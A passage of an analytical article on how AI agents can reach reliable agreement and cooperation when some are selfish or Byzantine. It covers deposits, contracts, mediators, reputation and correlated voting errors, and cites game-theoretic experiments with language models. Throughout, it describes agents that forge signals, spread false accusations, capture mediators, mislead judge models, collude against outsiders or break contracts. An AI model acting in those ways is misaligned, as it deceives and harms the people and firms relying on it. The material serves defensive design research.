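| k | t | 3k/2 + 3t | 2(k + t) | Within the bound for n = 7? |
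|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 | No |

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give an example with seven players, k = 1 and t = 2, which falls just outside their own bound. *SNARE*, a work in progress by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), relaxes the condition to n > max(3t, 9(k + t)/5) for groups of more than ten. Under this condition, a group of 13 could tolerate a coalition of seven instead of six.

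The required deposit depends on how much the coalition could gain. For example, suppose two selfish agents and one Byzantine agent could together earn 100 from a double booking. Each conflicting booking needs five signatures. The four honest agents split into two pairs, so all three coalition members must sign both bookings, and one traitor is enough to stop them. The traitor's reward comes from the other two members' deposits. If the Byzantine agent leaves the whole gain to its partners, each selfish agent expects 50 from the fraud. Two deposits together must therefore exceed 50, so each agent has to deposit more than 25, a quarter of the total gain.

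This calculation assumes that selfish participants want money from a disagreement but otherwise prefer that the group reach a valid decision. It also assumes that they lose nothing by sending messages or computing, and that the designer knows an upper limit on the coalition's total gain. If that limit omits what the coalition could win by betting on an outside market, the reward may be too small to tempt anyone.

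Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe TRAP as (k,t)-robust up to a small error, but it does not fully meet that definition. If the three coalition members stay loyal to one another, both selfish members still gain 50. TRAP only gives each selfish member a reason to betray the coalition, much like the betrayal option that Geffner and Tennenholtz add for their pirates.

That reason disappears when the coalition has a single owner, because an owner who betrays itself is rewarded from its own deposits. By SNARE's figures, each member of a group of 101 needs to deposit only about $11,500 when the group decides on blocks worth $10 million and faces a coalition of 45 selfish and 20 Byzantine members. Three members have to betray the others, and one of them wins 60 deposits, or $690,000. But if one owner controlled all 65 keys, it would risk about $750,000 in deposits to gain up to $10 million. Deposits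 of this size protect the group only if it has already prevented Sybil attacks.

### Requiring more signatures instead

A designer can also make double bookings harder without rewarding anyone. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, distinguish Byzantine members from deceitful ones, who send conflicting messages to cause a disagreement, and benign ones, who fail in ways that never contribute to one, for example by crashing. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign members, agreement is possible if and only if

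n > 3t + d + 2q.

Seven agents can therefore tolerate one Byzantine and three deceitful members if a booking needs six signatures instead of five. Any two bookings with six signatures each share at least five signers, and the coalition has only four members. The deceitful agents cannot stall the group, because it excludes them once it discovers their conflicting signatures. This works whatever their motives and whether or not they share an owner.

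The disadvantage is that two silent agents can now stop all bookings, whereas the rule of five tolerates two. TRAP also tolerates two, and the TRAP paper proves that a protocol which does so cannot withstand larger coalitions without giving some members a reason to betray the others. The designer of the delivery schedule therefore has to decide whether two crashed agents or four double-signing ones are the greater danger.

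SNARE applies the same principle to groups of 5f + 1 members, at most f of whom may be Byzantine. It adds one round of messages with a threshold of 4f + 1, which prevents coalitions of up to 3f members, or nearly 60% of the group, from causing conflicting final decisions. It requires no deposits.

### How large a deposit must be

Requiring more signatures prevents double bookings but not skipped checks or false delivery notes, so deposits are still useful. Suppose an agent gains 100 by deviating, and the group detects the deviation with probability 0.8. If caught, the agent forfeits a deposit D. How large D must be to deter the agent depends on whether it can keep its gain when caught.

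If it keeps the gain, it receives 100 for certain and loses D in 80% of cases. Deviating does not pay if

100 − 0.8D < 0, so D > 125.

If it loses the gain on detection, it receives 100 in only 20% of cases:

0.2 × 100 − 0.8D < 0, so D > 25.

For a gain G and detection probability p, the deposit must exceed G/p if a detected agent keeps the gain, or (1 − p)G/p, which is G less, if it forfeits the gain.

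| Chance of detection | Deposit if the gain is kept | Deposit if the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 25 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 |

Reversing a fraudulent transaction thus reduces the deposit by four-fifths when detection is reliable, but hardly at all when detection is rare. Detection will often be rare when an AI agent's offence is a poor judgement that nobody can prove was dishonest.

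Outside payments also raise the required deposit, because the group can cancel a booking but usually cannot recover a bribe. If a competitor pays the agent 60 on top of the 100, and the agent loses only the 100 when caught, the deposit must exceed 25 + 60/0.8 = 100.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, uses the formula for the case where the agent keeps its gain, but divides by the share of the deposit that the agent forfeits. If an offender loses only half its deposit, the required deposit rises from 125 to 250. The proposal recommends tripling the result because designers may misjudge the chance of detection.

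Honest agents get their deposits back but cannot use the money while it is held. *AgentCity* puts the lost return on a deposit of $324,000 at about $89 a day and concludes that only agents with cheap access to capital would take on high-risk tasks. It suggests that small agents pool their deposits. But if ten agents share the loss equally, an offender bears only a tenth of it, which weakens the deterrent unless the other nine can make the offender repay them. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, likewise find that larger deposits discourage fraud but make honest work more expensive, and can change how much effort an honest agent makes.

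### Identity and liability for AI agents

Ford and Böhme's main escape requires a link from each agent to someone a court can reach. Legal systems do not yet provide one specifically for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) reports that no digital identity framework in force covers them, though Vietnam has a draft law that would link software to its owner's identity and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on the subject. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents either.

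Technical proposals are further along. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a registry in which every agent belongs to a user whose legal identity has passed a bank-style check. Cryptographic proofs let other agents confirm this. Such a registry could meet the condition of strong identities if the check is reliable and a court can reach the user. By contrast, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone create an identity. Gatta and colleagues point out that an owner can then abandon an agent after a fraud and start again with a new one.

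A Sybil attack is still possible when every agent has a verified owner. The threats in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) include swarms of agents that each have a valid identity, as well as owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. To prevent Sybil attacks, the group must also count all of an owner's agents, including those of its subsidiaries, as one participant. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a legal form that would help, the "A-corp", which is a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It acts only through a unique digital certificate, so every contract can be traced to its owners, and it holds property that a court can seize. One person could presumably own several A-corps, so a protocol would still have to look up who owns them.

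Several schemes use deposits. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines collateral with escrow, in which a neutral account holds an agent's fee until the work passes an evaluation. With escrow, an agent caught cheating loses a fee it would otherwise keep, which accounts for the difference between 125 and 25 in the example above. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent's provider registers a promise and deposits a reserve, which compensates users if a verifier confirms that the agent broke the promise. But the initial reserve has to cover only one payout, and later claims wait until there is more money. If the payout is 125 and the provider gains 100 from each of ten users it cheats at once, it gains 1,000 and risks only 125. The reserve must therefore grow with the number of users an agent can cheat before the first claim succeeds.

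No deposit can cover an outside gain of unknown size, so liability has to extend beyond the deposit. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an owner's liability to a bond while the agent stays within its authorised activities, and removing the limit when the agent goes beyond them. This could deter an owner from accepting a bribe if the rules don't authorise double-booking and the owner has enough assets to pay.

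The seven firms can arrange most of this by contract. They can make each owner liable for everything its agent signs, require firms to disclose common ownership, and have the operator hold the deposits. If they also want to admit anonymous agents, they can let those agents request slots but not sign bookings, so that extra identities give no one extra votes.

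## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation among AI agents

A contract between the seven firms can make each of them liable for what its agent signs in the delivery schedule. But the agents also deal with one another in ways that no protocol covers. Suppose two of them could warn each other about late trucks. Each earns 1 a week without any warnings, sending warnings costs 1, and receiving them is worth 2. The weekly payoffs are then:

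| | B sends warnings | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A sends warnings | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| A stays silent | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which sending warnings is cooperating and staying silent is defecting. Defecting always earns an agent 1 more than cooperating. *CoopEval*, which Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the same payoffs to compare four mechanisms that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate.

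### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The simplest mechanism is repetition. Suppose there is always an 80% chance that the two agents will deal with each other for another week, so they expect five weeks in total. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If both cooperate throughout, each expects 2 × 5 = 10. An agent that defects from the start gets 3 in the first week and 1 in each of the four later weeks it expects, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, an agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if the chance of another week is at least 50%.

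With reputation, agents change partners every week, and each new partner sees a record of what they did before. If every later partner knows about a defection, the calculation is the same as for repetition. If each partner knows about it only with probability q, an agent that always defects expects

3 + 4 × (1 × q + 3 × (1 − q)) = 15 − 8q.

Cooperating, which is worth 10, is then better only if q is above 62.5%.

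Partners also have to interpret the record. Suppose A sees from B's record that B defected against C. B may have cheated a good partner, or it may have refused to help a known cheat. If A shuns B in both cases, agents that punish cheats lose their reputation. To tell the cases apart, A also needs C's record, and to interpret that, it needs the records of C's earlier partners.

A mediator in *CoopEval* is a program that chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. Cheap talk cannot replace it in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that only receives advice still gains by defecting. For two agents, A and B, a good plan is to cooperate if both delegate and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for A than acting for itself, because A earns 2 rather than at most 1 if B delegates, and as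 much as it would by defecting if B does not. The plan fails if the mediator also cooperates on behalf of a lone delegator, because the other agent can then defect and earn 3.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose two agents agree that an agent that defects must pay the other 2. If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because the two payments cancel out. A therefore does better by cooperating whatever B does, and the same is true for any payment above 1.

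### One theorem for all four

*CoopEval* proves that these mechanisms can all support cooperation in theory. If a combination of actions gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then there is an equilibrium under each mechanism with those same higher payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires the fuller records that include partners' partners.

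The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the players' plans remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, even after someone has deviated, so the threats are believable. In the proofs, the players aim for the preferred combination and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. For contracts, each player that cooperates collects a payment from every other player, large enough to make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do.

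The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, just as universal shirking is in the delivery schedule.

### What six models did

To see which equilibrium language models would reach, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

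- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that same price minus 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

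Every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. An average of 1.77 points in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, becomes 0.77. Converting the results of each game in the same way gives:

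| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
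| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game and nearly matched contracts in the prisoner's dilemma. It did poorly in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

The averages also don't show who gained. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this mechanism. A contract can therefore make a group better off while much of the gain comes at one member's expense.

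### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. After signing a good contract, an agent should cooperate regardless of what it expects the others to do. With a good mediator, it only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, it has to interpret a partner's history and predict how future partners will interpret its own.

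The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, they reasoned about uncertainty over the other players' intentions in 58% of their decisions. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The fuller records, which an agent needs to tell punishment from cheating, led to less cooperation in all four games.

The mechanisms' guarantees also differed more in the experiment than in the theorem. When players see only three past rounds, or only a partner's own record, *CoopEval* proves only a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat to punish need not be believable. For contracts, it proves that cooperation is the best choice outright.

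Tewolde cautions that the study compared particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Reputation may have done badly because the agents saw raw histories and had no shared norm for judging them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. In its main game, one agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another that it will never meet again, and the recipient then posts a public message about what the helper did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Without messages, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode never helped. With messages, they helped in 98% and 100% of cases. When ratings of 0 or 1 replaced the messages, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant, and even then several models did worse than with messages.

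The ranking could also change once designers include each mechanism's running costs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing comparisons mostly omit these costs. For example, a purchasing agent that needs several model calls to negotiate a contract over one late truck may spend more than the warning is worth.

### Selection between models

*CoopEval* simulated owners replacing agents that earn little. All six models started with equal shares of a population. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average against the current mix gained share, and the others lost share.

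With no mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, died out, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, selection favoured cooperation. The average score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 under mediation and from 0.801 to 0.999 under contracts. This simulation could not be run for reputation, because partners change from round to round and no fixed line-up has its own payoffs.

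Models that did well in the original mix did not always do well in the final one. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest.

This result is encouraging for groups of selfish agents, but selection would not necessarily remove Byzantine ones. The simulation assumes that owners abandon agents with low earnings. However, an owner who wants to damage a competitor may keep a low-earning agent, and an owner who doesn't know that an agent is faulty has no reason to replace it.

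### Cooperating with similar agents

A later study tested a fifth mechanism, which tells agents how similar they are. If A expects B to make the same choice with probability s, switching from cooperation to defection earns A

3 × (1 − s) + 1 × s = 3 − 2s,

which is less than 2 if s is above 50%. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way when its choice does not cause B's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that many models do. As the reported similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six of nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout.

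The models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated signals could be used to manipulate agents. For example, a Byzantine agent that could forge a high score might persuade others to cooperate and then defect against them.

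### How one agent can undo everyone's cooperation

*CoopEval* included no deliberately Byzantine participants, and its theorem covers only selfish players that deviate alone. An example with all seven firms shows that *CoopEval*'s equilibria can be fragile if one participant is Byzantine.

Suppose each of the seven firms' agents has 1 unit to keep or contribute to a shared traffic forecast, and each unit contributed is worth 0.5 to every firm. Each gets 3.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. In the theorem's proof for repeated play, a single defection makes everyone defect from then on. One Byzantine agent therefore reduces the others' payoff from 3.5 to 1, even though the other six could still have earned 3 each by contributing. The mediator in the proof cooperates only if every agent delegates to it, and the contracts take effect only if every agent signs, so one agent can block either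 mechanism by staying out.

The designer could let the mediator contribute whenever at least six agents delegate. If the Byzantine agent stays out, the others then get 3 each. But a selfish agent that expects everyone else to delegate can get 4 by staying out, instead of 3.5 by delegating. If the Byzantine agent stays out with probability x, delegating is worth 3.5 − 0.5x and staying out is worth 4 − 3x, so a selfish agent delegates only if x is above 20%. The quorum game of Wong and colleagues has the same problem, because an agent that expects few faults exploits the margin that the designer left for faults.

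If the group can reserve the forecast for contributors, it can avoid this conflict by excluding the defector by name. The remaining six then keep their 3, and a selfish agent that stopped contributing would lose access to the forecast.

### A market with permanent defectors

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested mechanisms against agents that always defect. Eighteen selfish agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added scripted defectors every 50 rounds. These are the average earnings of the original agents in each period:

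| Mechanism | No defectors | 4 defectors | 8 defectors | 16 defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 |
| Contracts with a breach penalty | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 |
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 |

Mediation did best throughout. Earnings under contracts started 15% below those in the market without any mechanism, partly because negotiation led to far fewer trades (2,717 compared with 12,563). But they held up as defectors arrived, while earnings without a mechanism fell, and with 16 defectors the two were almost equal. The agents that could drop partners also kept their earnings, which suggests that excluding defectors by name can work.

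These rankings are tentative because Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with a single model. Their tests of smarter attackers have the same limitation. The most harmful attackers flooded the market with bait offers, and they cited real trades alongside accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. These tactics cut the other agents' earnings under mediation by 13.3%, compared with the scripted defectors. But the first version of the attack raised earnings by 14.0%, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

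### False ratings and poisoned records

In *CoopEval*, the simulator recorded every action correctly, so no agent could lie about another. Even true records can mislead. Suppose one of the seven purchasing agents is Byzantine, everyone knows it, and the others defect against it to protect themselves. If partners are random, an agent has met the Byzantine one at least once in its last three encounters with probability

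1 − (5/6)³ = 42%.

Anyone who sees only that agent's record will then see a defection. If others respond by defecting, their records will show defections too. *CoopEval* likewise suggests that a few non-cooperators could spoil reputation for everyone, but does not test this.

Zhu and colleagues did test false ratings. They added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents checked the messages against their own experience and earned more than the two attackers. This shows that the attack did not benefit the attackers, but not how much it harmed its victims, which is what matters if the attackers are Byzantine.

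An open system is also likely to face more than two attackers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) notes that manipulating reputations is rational when new identities are easy to create, as they are for language-model agents. *Anduin* (2026) reports that manipulating a typical reputation in active agent marketplaces costs only $0.0027, and proposes ratings that start from the payments a buyer has already made and follow payments onwards. Fake accounts that pay only one another then have no influence, and an attacker has to send real money to sellers the buyer already trusts. In the warehouse, where each firm has one key, false praise from invented customers is less dangerous than false accusations from a rival.

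### Captured mediators

The mediators in both studies were part of the simulation software and always followed their plans, so the good results for mediation assume an uncorrupted mediator. A captured mediator could cooperate on A's behalf and defect on B's, leaving A with 0. If A assigns this probability x, delegating has an expected payoff of 2 × (1 − x), compared with 1 for defecting, so A should stop delegating once x exceeds 50%. A captured mediator could also harm more agents than an ordinary Byzantine agent would, because it can betray everyone who delegates to it.

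Since the plan is public, the firms can prove any departure from it if agents sign their delegations and the mediator signs its actions. The proof does not undo the loss, but it lets the firms replace the mediator and claim damages from its operator.

A Byzantine participant could also influence the choice of mediator by proposing a bad plan and voting for it. The others can read the plan and refuse to delegate, which leaves them no better or worse off than if there were no mediator. Weaker models may not notice the flaw; GPT-4o and Qwen had trouble delegating consistently even to the winning mediators.

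### Contracts that nobody enforces

An enforced contract can deter a selfish partner and, with a larger payment, can also protect a participant from a Byzantine one. In the example of the late trucks, any payment above 1 deters a selfish agent. A Byzantine agent may defect anyway, leaving its partner with 0 plus the payment, so the payment must be at least 2 for the partner to be as well off as if both had cooperated.

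Both effects depend on enforcement. If the defector has to make the payment of 2 only with probability e, a selfish agent expects 3 − 2e from defecting, so the contract deters it only if e is above 50%. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts without enforcement. Models acting as a customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks with uncertain prices and deliveries. When their partner cooperated, the models broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of runs. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not lower this rate. Direct instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives, cut it to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned considerably less.

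These agents were selfish rather than Byzantine, so a contract without enforcement fails even when no agent intends harm. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to enforce terms in a game where players spend coloured chips to cross a board and need chips from each other. Some contracts were short programs that transferred a chip automatically when a player reached an agreed square. Others were written in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation each turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

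Neither method fully protects against a Byzantine partner. A player that has no chip left when a programmed transfer is due scores 0 for the whole game. This deters a selfish player, but a Byzantine one could spend its chips on purpose and leave its partner stranded without compensation. The firms could prevent this by having the warehouse operator hold the promised payment in advance. With contracts in ordinary language, a Byzantine agent might choose wording that misleads the judge, who, like a mediator, is a third party that everyone has to trust.

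Enforcement can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. The theorem covers any outcome that all the players prefer, even if it harms people outside the game. If two hauliers' agents sign a contract that fines the first to lower its price, the mechanism works as designed and the seven firms pay more. Tewolde lists harmful collusion and deceptive adversaries among the subjects of ongoing work.

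## Reaching a correct joint answer when some AI agents are Byzantine

Contracts, deposits and mediators give agents a reason to keep their agreements, but an agent can try honestly and still be wrong. Suppose the purchasing agents have to decide whether a steel supplier will deliver on Tuesday despite a strike at the port. The firms need one correct joint answer, because wrongly expecting the delivery would leave the unloading bay idle and wrongly ruling it out would leave a factory without steel.

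### Agreement without correctness

A classical agreement protocol guarantees that all non-Byzantine agents settle on the same answer, and that if they all start with the same answer, they keep it. Neither guarantee depends on whether the answer is correct. If they all wrongly believe that the steel will arrive, they will agree on that wrong answer even when the protocol works perfectly.

A signed certificate does not guarantee that most honest agents support the verdict. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which a successful round ends with a certificate proving that enough agents signed the same verdict. While auditing their own design, they found that two Byzantine agents could get a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents rejected. In their example, ten agents judge whether some evidence supports a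 claim. Five honest agents find the evidence insufficient, and three find that it supports the claim. The two Byzantine agents vote with the three, and the published tie-break rule settles the tie as "support". The five agents that voted for "support" supply all the signatures the certificate needs. Xu and colleagues now require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, which blocks this attack, but the certificate still proves only which agents signed.

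Language-model agents often fail to agree on an answer, correct or not. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, agents agreed on one of the starting numbers in only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failures were timeouts.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and added two Byzantine agents in some runs. In theory, seven agents in total are enough to tolerate two Byzantine ones, yet the honest agents agreed in only 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings. The theory shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents improvising from a prompt don't follow one. Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to remove the highest and lowest proposals before the models saw them, deleting as many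 at each end as there were Byzantine agents. With this filter, the honest agents agreed in every run with two Byzantine agents.

The Byzantine agents in this test pushed for extreme values, which the filter removes. A subtler attacker could stay within the range of the honest proposals. The filter also can't help if the honest agents all err in the same direction, for instance if they all underestimate how long strikes last.

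### A vote on a yes-or-no question

Suppose five agents vote on whether the steel will arrive. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three agents are, and the chance of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

Now suppose two of the five are Byzantine and always vote for the wrong answer. A single mistake among the other three then completes a wrong majority, which happens with probability

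1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

Trusting one of the five agents at random would give a wrong answer 52% of the time, so the vote hardly helps. The calculation also assumes that a trusted party counts the votes, because five agents can't guarantee agreement on their own when two of them are Byzantine.

Adding honest agents repairs the vote, as long as their errors are independent too:

| Number of agents | Wrong majority, none Byzantine | Wrong majority, two Byzantine |
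|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| 13 | 0.7% | 5.0% |

Seven agents can rule out double bookings when two of them are Byzantine, but they get the steel question wrong about a quarter of the time. The group needs nine members before its majority answer is more accurate than one honest agent's answer.

### What shared errors do to the vote

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that on a share c of questions, all honest agents give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time. On the remaining questions they err independently. The correlation between two honest agents' errors is then c, and the vote of five comes out as follows:

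| Correlation | Wrong majority, none Byzantine | Wrong majority, two Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.4 | 11.5% | 37.3% |
| 0.9 | 18.6% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 1, the five honest agents effectively act as one agent with five votes. The last column falls because honest agents that are right together can outvote the two Byzantine ones. This drop is a poor reason to use copies of one agent, because an email that misleads one copy may mislead them all, and the error rate would then no longer be 20%.

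Adding more copies does not solve the problem, because in this model the chance of a wrong majority in a large group cannot fall below 0.2 × c, which is 8% at a correlation of 0.4. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar lower limit from a more general model. When they fitted their model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models, it predicted the committees' losses better if it allowed for shared errors.

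Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation for copies. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent agents. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers without a shared bias would have cut it by at least 74%.

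Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Using different models helps, but their errors can still be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose and deliberately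 included items on which people disagreed.

The pattern also appears where answers are less debatable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. But the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, did better together than any one of them, even though they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so replacing a duplicate with a model from another family helps more than adding another duplicate.

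Using more accurate models may not stop agents from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different developers.

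### How group size can change the outcome

Large groups of copies of the same model can also turn its slight preference into a certainty, or reverse that preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a naming game. The game repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the group. Neither word is correct, so the study measures bias by comparing how often groups settle on a word with how often a single agent picks it at the start.

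A single GPT-4o agent had almost no preference between "African" and "White". Groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, groups of ten in 72.0%, groups of 100 in 98.1% and groups of 1,000 in every run. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

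Early chance matches decide which word wins in small groups, but chance averages out in larger ones, where the outcome depends on how the model responds to its recent encounters. Simple voting can also amplify a leaning, since a 60–40 preference almost always wins in a large enough electorate, but it cannot explain the reversals, which come from how the models react to one another.

Flint and colleagues simulated large populations by recording a model's word probabilities for every possible memory and having simulated agents follow them. They checked that the simulations closely matched games with the real models. All agents in a group ran on the same model, so mixed groups may behave differently. But if a thousand purchasing agents on one model had to coordinate on one of two equally good hauliers, one haulier might get all the business, even if no single agent favours it.

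### Weights and outside checks

If errors are not independent, the group needs other information about which answers to trust, such as each agent's record. For independent voters, each with a known error rate e, the best weight for a vote is ln((1 − e)/e). An agent that is wrong 20% of the time gets a weight of 1.4, and one that is wrong 5% of the time gets 2.9, so the more accurate agent outvotes two of the less accurate ones but not three. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses trust scores to reduce the voting power of malicious models.

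However, weighting cannot undo errors that agents share. The established weighting methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they were given the correct answers. A Byzantine agent can also answer well until its weight is high, then lie about an important delivery.

An outside check is more powerful where one exists. If ordinary software can test whether a proposed delivery plan works, the group needs only one workable plan. If three honest agents each independently have a 20% chance of failing to find one, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%, however many bad plans the Byzantine agents submit. Nobody can test in advance whether the steel will arrive on Tuesday, but the agents can at least ask for evidence, such as the supplier's signed confirmation that the load has left the port.

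### Four methods for language-model agents

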